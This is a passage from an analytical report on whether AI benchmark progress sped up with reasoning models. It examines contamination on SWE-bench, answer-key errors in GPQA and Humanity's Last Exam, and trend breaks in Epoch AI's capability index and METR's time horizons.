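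OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark was that the answers had appeared in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only" that was not in the task description, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models for up to 15 turns per task, to test for memorized answers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one official fix word for word. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue report and the fix, including line numbers.

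Earlier checks had found much less sign of memorisation. Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before and after the start of 2023, giving each model the files that needed changing. Claude 2 solved 4.9% of the older tasks and 4.2% of the newer ones. GPT-4 solved 2.0% of the older tasks and none of the newer ones, but it was tested on only a quarter of the tasks. Yang and colleagues also found no relation between SWE-agent's success and the age of a task. These checks can miss memorisation that affects old and new tasks equally, and the choice of projects makes this a risk. Django, a very popular web framework, accounts for 850 of the original 2,294 tasks (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). A model that knows Django well therefore has an advantage on more than a third of the test.

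If memorisation helped later models more than earlier ones, the scores overstate real progress after 2024. That makes a break at o1 or o3 less likely and the sharp rise in 2026 more doubtful. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and Vals AI stopped testing new models on it in September 2026 because scores had saturated.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer, 731 of them are public, and OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. Models with similar scores on Verified can also score further apart on Pro. Kaliaperumal lists Claude Fable 5 at 80.0% on Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6%, although GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead on Verified.

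The best public scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. That is 3.9 log-odds units a year, twice the earlier rate on SWE-bench Verified. The increase is consistent with faster progress in 2026, but the two rates come from different tests, and Pro has no scores from before reasoning models.

SWE-bench Pro had similar faults. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Some of the broken tasks reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones, so the errors could push scores in either direction. Both benchmarks reuse old code changes, and OpenAI attributes the faults to this reuse, because programmers wrote the accompanying tests to check one particular fix. It now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing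 models.

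## What do graduate-level science questions show before scores reach the ceiling?

On GPQA Diamond, o1 was about eight months ahead of the earlier trend. The next model, o3, was about a year ahead when OpenAI announced it and five months ahead when it was released. The trend line is based on only four models, so these leads are less certain than the one on MATH. Scores after 2025 don't measure the pace of progress well, because the best models miss fewer than ten of the 198 questions and the answer key may contain nearly that many errors.

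### How GPQA was built

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), subject experts wrote its 448 four-option questions and designed them to be hard to answer with a web search. In one example from the UK government's *GPQA* documentation, two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the solver has to pick an energy difference large enough to tell them apart. By the uncertainty principle, a state that lasts *τ* seconds has an energy uncertainty of about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ / *τ* electronvolts, or 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ for the shorter-lived state. Only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger.

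One of GPQA's creators described the checking process in a post on an NYU website. An expert in the same field answered each question and commented on it, the question's writer could then revise it once, and a second expert answered it. Three skilled people from outside the field then tried it with full access to the web. They averaged more than 35 minutes per question, partly because they earned large bonuses for right answers. The project cost about $120,000, not counting the creator's own salary.

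The Diamond subset contains the 198 questions that best separated experts from non-experts. For each question, either both experts answered correctly, or one did and the other made a clear mistake. Most of the non-experts also answered incorrectly.

### Four scores for human experts

| Group | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert checkers | All questions collected | 65% |
| Expert checkers, forgiving clear mistakes | All questions collected | 74% |
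| Expert checkers | Diamond | 81.3% |
| PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | Just under 70% |
| Skilled non-experts | All questions collected | 34% |
| Skilled non-experts | Diamond | 22.1% |

The first two scores, 65% and 74%, come from the same answers. Experts disagreed with the question writer 35% of the time, but in a quarter of those cases they later described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement gives the higher score, which estimates the share of questions that have a sound answer rather than how well experts do on them.

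*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) reports an expert score of 81.3% on Diamond. This overstates expert ability because these experts' own answers decided which questions were included. The same selection pushed the non-experts' score below the 25% expected from guessing.

OpenAI's experts answered the questions after the selection, so their score is the fairest comparison. Human Progress, quoting a news report, puts that score at just under 70%. o1 scored 77%, which is above expert level by that standard but below 81.3%. OpenAI added that o1 was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, but not more capable than a PhD in every respect.

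### From 36% to 96%

Most of the reported scores below come from the companies that made the models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Unveils Claude 3 Models, Highlighting Opus and Its Near-Human Capabilities* (2024) gives the scores for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and CodeSOTA's *GPQA*, a results directory, gives those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond* lists the scores from December 2025 onwards. Epoch AI ran the independent tests, except those for Gemini 3.1 Pro (Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*) and GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*). The last column corrects for guessing and assumes a ceiling of 100%.

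| Date | Model | Reported score | Independent score | Corrected log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (tested later) | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 36% | −1.79 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 50.4% | | −0.67 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 53.6% | 49% | −0.48 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4% | | −0.17 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 73.3% | | 0.59 |
| September 2024 (announced) | o1 | 77.3% | | 0.83 |
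| December 2024 (announced) | o3, early checkpoint | 87.7% | | 1.63 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 83.3% | | 1.25 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 1.61 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 1.45 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.2% | | 2.31 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 95.5% | 2.50 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 94.4% | | 2.52 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 96.3% | 2.96 |

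Some lists show o1-preview at 78%. This is a majority-vote score, and it is probably wrong, because the 78.3% OpenAI published for the whole test is higher than the 74.2% average of its majority-vote scores for the three subjects.

Companies don't seem to have inflated their results much. Epoch AI compared its own runs with reported scores for eight leading models and found no statistically significant differences. Its test could have missed a gap of four or five points, but the observed gaps were smaller. The seven scores that companies reported themselves were about one point higher than Epoch's on average, and the largest difference was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

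Other testers get lower scores than the companies report. *VeRA* (2026), which averages five attempts at each question, reports 81.9% for GPT-5 and 82.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, each about four points below the company's figure. At the earlier rate of progress, scores rose by that much in roughly three months.

Bad settings can lower scores far more. *The Metanym Game* (2026) first limited each reply to 2,048 tokens, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82 of the 198 questions right (41%). On 103 questions, its reply contained no readable answer, usually because it had reached the limit. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens and repeating the failed questions brought the score to 80.8%, still well below the 95.5% that Vals AI measured. Such limits mostly lower the scores of models that write long answers, so a careless comparison could hide much of the gain from reasoning training.

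There is little sign that models had simply memorised the questions. *VeRA* also tested 16 models on 871 altered versions of the Diamond questions, and they averaged 79.4%, compared with 79.3% on the originals. As with altered mathematics problems, this is only a partial check, and language models validated the new answers.

### How far ahead were o1 and o3?

Only one model in the table came out before 2024, which is too few to calculate a rate for the baseline that ends in 2023. The longer baseline has four models, three of them released within less than four months. A line fitted to their reported scores rises by 1.2 log-odds units a year and predicts 63% for 12 September 2024. Given the scatter in the four scores, the 95% prediction range is 52% to 73%, so o1-preview was at the very top of the range and o1 was clearly above it.

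The next table shows how many years ahead of the line each model was, and how that number changes under a few reasonable or tempting alternatives. The last two rows allow for faulty questions.

| Baseline | o1-preview | o1 | o3, as announced | o3, as released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, 100% ceiling | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 given 39% | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 dated to November 2023 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
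| 97% ceiling | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 93% ceiling | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

GPT-4's score and date strongly affect the comparison because it is the only early data point. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* gives its score as 39%, perhaps because of a different prompt, and the extra three points add about four months to o1's lead. Dating GPT-4 to November 2023, when GPQA came out, more than doubles the earlier rate and removes the break in the trend. That date is wrong here because GPT-4 had been available since March, but a chart that plots scores by publication date would contain the same error without anyone noticing.

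Scores for ordinary models didn't speed up in the same way. Llama 4 Maverick, an ordinary model from April 2025, had a reported score of 69.8%, about three months behind the earlier trend. It may not have been the best ordinary model of its time, so this is only a rough check. Epoch AI estimated how much extra training compute reasoning was worth on different tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest thinking setting, the estimate was four times higher on practice AIME exams than on GPQA Diamond, so reasoning seems to have helped more with mathematics than with science.

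The gains within science were also uneven. In OpenAI's single-attempt results, accuracy rose from 59.5% with GPT-4o to 92.8% with o1 in physics, from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, and from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. In corrected log-odds, these gains are 2.4, 1.5 and 0.4 units. Physics may have gained most because its questions often depend mainly on calculation. The biology gain means very little, because it amounts to one or two of Diamond's 19 biology questions.

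### Which differences are noise?

With 198 questions, the standard error of a score is about 3.6 percentage points at 50%, 3.0 at 77% and 1.5 at 95%. The rise from GPT-4o's 50.6% to o1's 77.3% in OpenAI's own comparison is nearly six standard errors of the difference, and the rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview is three. Chance doesn't plausibly explain either rise, but it could explain the four-point difference between o1-preview and o1, and the four-point drop in o3's score between its announcement and its release.

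Sampling error also affects the trend. If GPT-4's score is off by up to one standard error, the earlier rate could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.6 units a year instead of 1.2, and o1's lead could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0 years.

These calculations treat each model's luck as independent, which overstates the uncertainty when two models answer the same questions. A better method counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is like a coin toss. The chance that six out of six favour the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3%, while for five out of five it is 6%. So if each model answers every question once, a gap of fewer than six questions, or about three points, can't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

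Most of the rankings in 2026 fail this test. On There's An AI For That, the six best scores for December 2025 to April 2026 range from 93.2% to 94.4%, a difference of about two and a half questions. In Vals AI's final results, from 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, by then more than six months old, led GPT-5.6 Sol by half a question and Grok 4.6 by one and a half. Half questions are possible when a tester averages several runs.

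### How many of the answers are wrong?

GPQA's creator expected some mistakes from the start. The rule for choosing Diamond questions suggests that all of them have sound answers, but an expert can pick the intended option for the wrong reason. The creator therefore estimated that 74% to 100% of the questions were sound, and guessed that the share was near the top of that range.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, had 20 specialists, 17 of whom had a PhD in a relevant field, check step-by-step solutions to all 198 questions and report any problems. The solutions were based on the question writers' explanations. The researchers marked seven questions as unreliable because the specialists disagreed with the writer. For several of the seven, one of the original checkers had also had doubts. If no model could match the answer key on any of the seven, the ceiling would be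 191 out of 198, or 96.5%.

This is the best audit available, but it could undercount or overcount errors. The specialists saw the official answer before judging it, so they were more likely to overlook errors than if they had solved the questions themselves. A disagreement between two experts also doesn't prove that the question writer was wrong.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for errors without asking experts. They collected answers from 114 models and fitted two curves to each question, one in which stronger models are more likely to choose the official answer and one in which they are less likely. When the second curve fits better, the official answer is suspect. Six of the 165 GPQA questions they could analyse had this pattern. In one, the official answer is to run laboratory tests on an imaginary drug molecule before computer simulations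 of how it binds, but strong models tend to choose narrowing down its possible forms by their chemical properties.

If all six answers were wrong and the rest of Diamond's were right, the ceiling would be 97%. But Land and Bikel treat the GPQA answer key as correct, since they had no experts to check it. The question writers included tempting wrong options, and a strong model may choose one that a weak model understands too little to find plausible.

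The ceiling would be 93% only if the two lists shared no questions and all 13 questions were impossible. Several models have scored above 93%, so that figure is almost certainly too low, unless the models had learned some of the wrong answers. As with SWE-bench's faulty tests, a flaw doesn't always stop a model from giving the expected response. One quantum computing question in GPQA misuses a term and contains an incorrect formula, but a physicist told the creator that the intended option was still identifiable. The creator predicted that, near the ceiling, higher scores would increasingly reflect skill at guessing what mistakes question writers make.

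### Did progress slow down after 2025?

It looks that way in percentage points, but the answer depends almost entirely on the ceiling. The table gives yearly rates of progress between pairs of models, in percentage points and corrected log-odds.

| Scale | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 19 | 13 | 4 |
| Log-odds, 100% ceiling | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
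| Log-odds, 97% ceiling | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Log-odds, 93% ceiling | 1.3 | Can't be calculated | Can't be calculated |

The estimated change in the pace of progress in 2026 depends on the maximum score assumed to be possible. If the answer key is perfect, progress slowed by about a quarter. If 3% of the questions are impossible, it sped up by half. If the maximum is 93%, the formula gives no result, because GPT-5.2 Pro had already scored higher.

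The apparent acceleration is no more trustworthy than the slowdown. If the ceiling is 97%, GPT-6 Astra scored less than two questions below it, and one more mistake would have cut the last rate from 2.3 to 1.6. The final comparison also sets a company's own score against an independent one. The choice of ceiling matters much less for o1, whose lead over the trend changes by only about a tenth of a year across the three assumptions.

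Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA clearly saturated, and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models.

### Humanity's Last Exam

A harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, can show whether models still had room to improve in early 2026. It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, covering more than a hundred subjects across science, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. The test came out in early 2025, after o1, so it has no trend from before reasoning models.

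Models rank in much the same order on Humanity's Last Exam as on GPQA. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found a correlation of 0.89 between the two sets of scores, though across only nine models. But the exam left far more room for improvement. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, tested leading models on the questions without images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 39.0% and GPT-5.2 33.4%, when the best GPQA scores were already above 93%.

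The answer key for Humanity's Last Exam is much worse than GPQA's. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for biology, checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. The organisers also accepted only questions that leading models got wrong. This makes the exam hard, but it also favours questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

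Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba then reviewed the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several models made eight attempts at each question, and a second group of experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Many of the corrections affected only the explanation, which doesn't count towards a score.

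GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on questions with a corrected problem or answer, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on the whole test. The ratio of the overall gain to the gain on corrected questions implies that about 26% of the test was corrected, and the figures for most of the other models give the same share. The original exam's ceiling was therefore probably around 74%, or lower if some of the uncertain questions are also wrong.

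The corrected scores may be slightly too high. The experts used models' answers as evidence when deciding which questions were faulty, so they were more likely to find errors where models disagreed with the answer key than where models gave the same wrong answer. Even so, the best corrected score was only 48%. Models in early 2026 still couldn't solve many difficult questions, and GPQA scores flattened at least partly because the test had few such questions left.

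## Do indices that combine many benchmarks show a break?

Indices that combine many benchmarks show a break in 2024. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about twice as fast after the break as before it, and growth in METR's time horizon sped up by a similar factor. Combined measures can track progress for longer than MATH or GPQA could, because they include harder tests that still measure gains after the easier ones saturate. The break is less clear when gains are expressed as years of progress at the earlier rate. By that measure, o1 was roughly a year ahead of trend on the ECI but on trend in METR's original tests. The ECI and METR's time horizon also overlap too much to count as separate confirmations.

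### A bend in April 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and scored 149 models, 17 of which had set a record on release. The researchers fitted a line with one bend to those 17 records. They tried 5,000 dates for the bend and kept the one that gave the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

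A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone proves little. Epoch AI therefore compared the two with standard scores that penalise extra parameters:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of fitted parameters, *n* is the number of data points and *L* is how probable the data are if the fitted line is right. Lower scores are better. The straight line scored 48.8 on AIC and 50.4 on BIC, and the bent line scored 43.6 and 47.0. The AIC gap of 5.2 favours the bent line by a factor of e^(5.2/2), or about 13. The BIC gap of 3.4 favours it by a factor of between 5 and 6.

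To see how much the result depended on particular models, the researchers redrew the data at random many times and refitted the lines.

| Estimate | Best fit | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the bend | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the bend | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

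This evidence supports the speed-up fairly well, but its estimated date is oddly early, with the whole interval falling before o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024. One reason is that the method requires the two lines to meet, so it can't represent a jump. If scores jump in September and then rise faster, the best-fitting bent line starts to steepen some months earlier.

A data problem probably also made the date earlier. The December analysis gives Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024. Epoch AI's later data list two versions of that model separately, with scores of 127.2 for the May version and 132.7 for the September version.

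The rate before the bend is also slow largely because the record barely rose for almost a year after GPT-4. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 7 points above GPT-3.5, but Claude 3 Opus, the next model to set a record, added less than a point. Some of the acceleration in 2024 was therefore a recovery from an unusual pause. A line through only the five record-setters released by the end of 2023 rises by about 15 points a year, and measured against that line there would be no break. But it is a poor baseline, because four of the five models came out within 14 weeks of one another and their scores are very uncertain.

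### How often does the test find a break that isn't there?

Searching thousands of dates for a bend makes it easy to find one in noise. Ho and colleagues measured this risk when they tested whether their version of the index could detect a sudden acceleration. They simulated models whose ability improved at a known rate, generated benchmark scores from those abilities and tried to recover the trend from the scores alone. They fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models and flagged an acceleration if the slope at least doubled.

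With a realistic amount of noise, the test detected a true doubling within two or three months. But it also raised an alarm in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had accelerated, and this false-alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the test catches every real doubling, someone who beforehand thought a doubling as likely as not should be only about 72% confident of one after an alarm.

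In the real data, Ho and colleagues found a bend in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold speed-up fell just short of the twofold threshold, so the test didn't raise an alarm. Epoch AI's December analysis found a bend in the same month, but this agreement isn't a replication, because both analyses use nearly the same method and draw on the same collection of scores. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, and looking for other evidence before concluding that progress has sped up.

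### Eight curves, tested on later data

Judging each curve by how well it predicts scores that weren't used to fit it can guard against false alarms. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML. For the ECI, the first forecasts used data up to June 2024, and the researchers refitted the curves each time they added an observation.

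Of the eight candidates, the simplest was one straight line for all models. Another used separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models, and a third allowed at most one bend. The other five steepened gradually, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. The December analysis had not tested any gradually steepening curve, so it couldn't distinguish a sudden break from steady acceleration.

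The two separate lines predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models had a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. This result held when the researchers interpolated values for the days between records, which keeps frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration.

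This is better evidence than a good fit to past scores, but it doesn't establish one shape for the trend. Epoch AI repeated the comparison while leaving out one observation at a time, and several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the best model. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did so abruptly. The two-line model also benefited from hindsight, because the researchers already knew that reasoning models would matter, while a forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to add a second line.

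The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of reasoning training, because over the same few months companies used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power for each answer and had them write out their reasoning. For this reason, Epoch AI treats the division into two groups as imperfect.

The mathematics index partly makes up for FrontierMath's lack of an early record. It combines MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME, FrontierMath and results from MathArena. Epoch AI fitted the same kind of S-curve as in the ECI, but to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks, so each question has its own difficulty and slope.

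The index can show an acceleration across competition and research-level mathematics that could not appear on MATH alone because MATH was too easy. But it assumes that one ability explains performance on all the tests, so it would hide any difference between the effects of reasoning training on FrontierMath and on school competitions.

### A jump, then a faster slope

Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis most clearly separates the jump from the change in slope. It fits one line to 13 reasoning models and another to 10 non-reasoning models, each the best of its kind on release. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. Each year after that, the lead grew by roughly another 1.2 years of progress at that rate.

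The two lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards. This fits the explanation that the bend is dated oddly early because the method can't represent a jump, so it has to start the faster slope before the first reasoning model.

The table shows how far ahead of the earlier trend several models were. The first comparison uses Epoch AI's line for ordinary models, which isn't strictly an earlier trend because five of its ten models came out after o1-preview. The second comparison uses only the nine models that set records from December 2021 to May 2024, with scores from the December 2025 analysis.

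| Model | ECI, September 2026 data | Years ahead of ordinary models' line | Years ahead of the line before o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 2.9 | |

For o1, both answers are close to the one-year lead on MATH. The lead keeps growing after o1, but MATH couldn't have shown this growth because its scores had reached the ceiling.

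However, non-reasoning models also sped up. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, their best score rose by 3 points a year. From then until GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it rose by 11 points a year, not far below the rate for reasoning models. The 90% intervals around these scores are barely wide enough for the earlier and later non-reasoning rates to be equal.

Some ordinary models had learned from reasoning models by then, and slow progress in the year after GPT-4 made the earlier rate look low. But ordinary models would also appear to accelerate if Lewis's objection to the index is right, which is a reason not to attribute the whole change in slope to reasoning training.

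The evidence for a jump is stronger, because rescaling the scores doesn't change the order of the models. In Epoch AI's data, no non-reasoning model scored higher than o1-mini until GPT-4.5, which came out five and a half months later. When o1 came out in December 2024, it scored 7.5 points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best non-reasoning model at the time.

### A second acceleration?

Public reasoning models have followed their trend line closely since 2024. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored half a point above it. In the following two months, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about two points below the extended line, within the expected scatter. The data, which end in August 2026, show no further acceleration.

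The evidence for a break comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used data on Anthropic's unreleased models. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI rose about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and notes that the case is weaker on public models alone.

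This would be separate from the 2024 break, with a different suspected cause. METR attributes most of it to AI systems doing AI research. Outsiders can't check that properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the finding is right, charts of public models understate how fast the leading companies' best systems are improving.

### METR's time horizon

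The time horizon is more concrete than the ECI, because its unit is human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group measures it:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task, or uses an estimate if there are no reliable timings.
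2. A model attempts each task several times, using software that lets it run commands. Programs grade the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits an S-curve that relates the model's success rate to task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The contractors who do the tasks have about five years of experience on average, but they start each task without background knowledge. A two-hour horizon therefore means work that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

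METR first reported in March 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and retested 14 models. The next table gives the doubling time in days. The first row comes from a line fitted to GPT-2, GPT-3 and two versions of GPT-4. METR did not retest GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the new tasks, so both columns use those two models' old results.

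| Period | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to the end of 2023 | 192 | 225 |
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 | 196 |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

From 2024, growth was therefore about 1.8 times as fast as before on the original tasks and 2.5 times as fast on the expanded ones. The figures differ because the new tasks lowered older models' results and raised newer models' results. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR considers the expanded set an improvement, but thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

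The change affects the size of a lead even more. The next table extends the line through the four models released by the end of 2023.

| Model | Years ahead, original tasks | Years ahead, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | −0.3 | |
| o1 | −0.1 | |
| o3 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

On the original tasks, moving the end of the baseline to September 2024 adds one more record-setting model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and increases each lead by only about a tenth of a year. Changing the tasks adds more than a year to the leads of o3 and GPT-5. In late 2024, someone using only the original tasks could reasonably have concluded that reasoning models were continuing the trend.

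AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar conclusion the following summer in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and judged that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps.

### How far can the latest horizons be trusted?

METR's tasks are now barely long enough to measure the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. No task is longer than 30 hours. People have been timed completing only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the length of the rest.

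In a note on its statistical choices, METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mostly because it did very well on a few of them. The timings are also noisy, since a single person's time is typically within a factor of three of a task's true length. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

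These errors matter less for the trend than their size suggests. Cutting a horizon by 35% removes about 0.6 of a doubling, or two months of progress at the recent rate. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including people's failed attempts. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

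The slope could still be biased if METR assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks. The long tasks would then have misleadingly short times, and recent models' horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. The reanalysis also kept METR's choice of tasks, which had already changed the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

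### Are the two measures independent?

The two records are only partly independent. One reason is that they follow many of the same models. GPT-4, o1, o3 and GPT-5 are important points in both, so anything unusual about the timing of those releases affects both trends. For example, progress was slow in the year after GPT-4. On METR's expanded tasks, the horizon of the best GPT-4 model rose only from 3.5 to 3.6 minutes between March and November 2023. Starting a trend at the end of such a pause makes later progress look faster on either measure.

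METR's time horizons and Ho and colleagues' capability scores also seem to measure much the same ability. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's data to fit a formula that predicts time horizons from capability scores, then tested it on the rest. The predictions explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Some of that agreement is expected because any two measures that rise steadily over the years will be correlated. But the capability scores predicted horizons better than most individual benchmarks did, which explained a median of 62%. The agreement can't come only from shared coding tasks either, since scores on SWE-bench Verified predicted the horizons worse than guessing the average.

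The formula also allows a comparison of the two accelerations:

time horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

*C*, the capability score on Ho and colleagues' original scale, rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards. These rates imply that the time horizon doubled every 195 days before that date and every 100 days after it. METR's doubling times are 196 days for the long-run trend and 89 or 109 days from 2024. The formula was fitted to METR's data, so the average rates were bound to be similar, but it does not force both growth rates to double at about the same time.

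This is real but limited corroboration. METR measures difficulty by timing people, while the index estimates it from models' scores, so a mistake in one procedure wouldn't necessarily affect the other. Both could still be wrong if newer tasks separate models more sharply than older ones, as Lewis suggests. When Epoch AI applied its one-bend method to METR's original data, however, it found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, which is smaller and later than the bend in the ECI.

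The combined mathematics index adds less evidence than an independent third source would, because it and the ECI both include FrontierMath. The evidence for a second acceleration has a similar weakness. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's internal index correlates well with METR's results, perhaps because both rely heavily on long coding tasks.

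Together, the measures are good evidence that progress sped up in 2024 on mathematics, programming and similar work, but much weaker evidence about AI in general. Epoch AI points out that companies have deliberately worked on these subjects, where programs can check the answers. Two measures that both favour such tasks could agree even if progress was slower elsewhere.

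## Which benchmarks show little or no break?

Reasoning training made little difference to scores on creative writing and guessing where a photo was taken, and only a modest difference on short factual questions. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, scores rose with no detectable break. Most other benchmarks showed clear gains, but benchmarks over-represent the kind of task that reasoning models train on.

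### Matched pairs

Epoch AI searched its benchmark collection for pairs of models in which one is probably the reasoning version of the other, such as o1 and GPT-4o. It then compared the average scores of the reasoning and non-reasoning models on each benchmark. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but led by more than five percentage points on most of the others.

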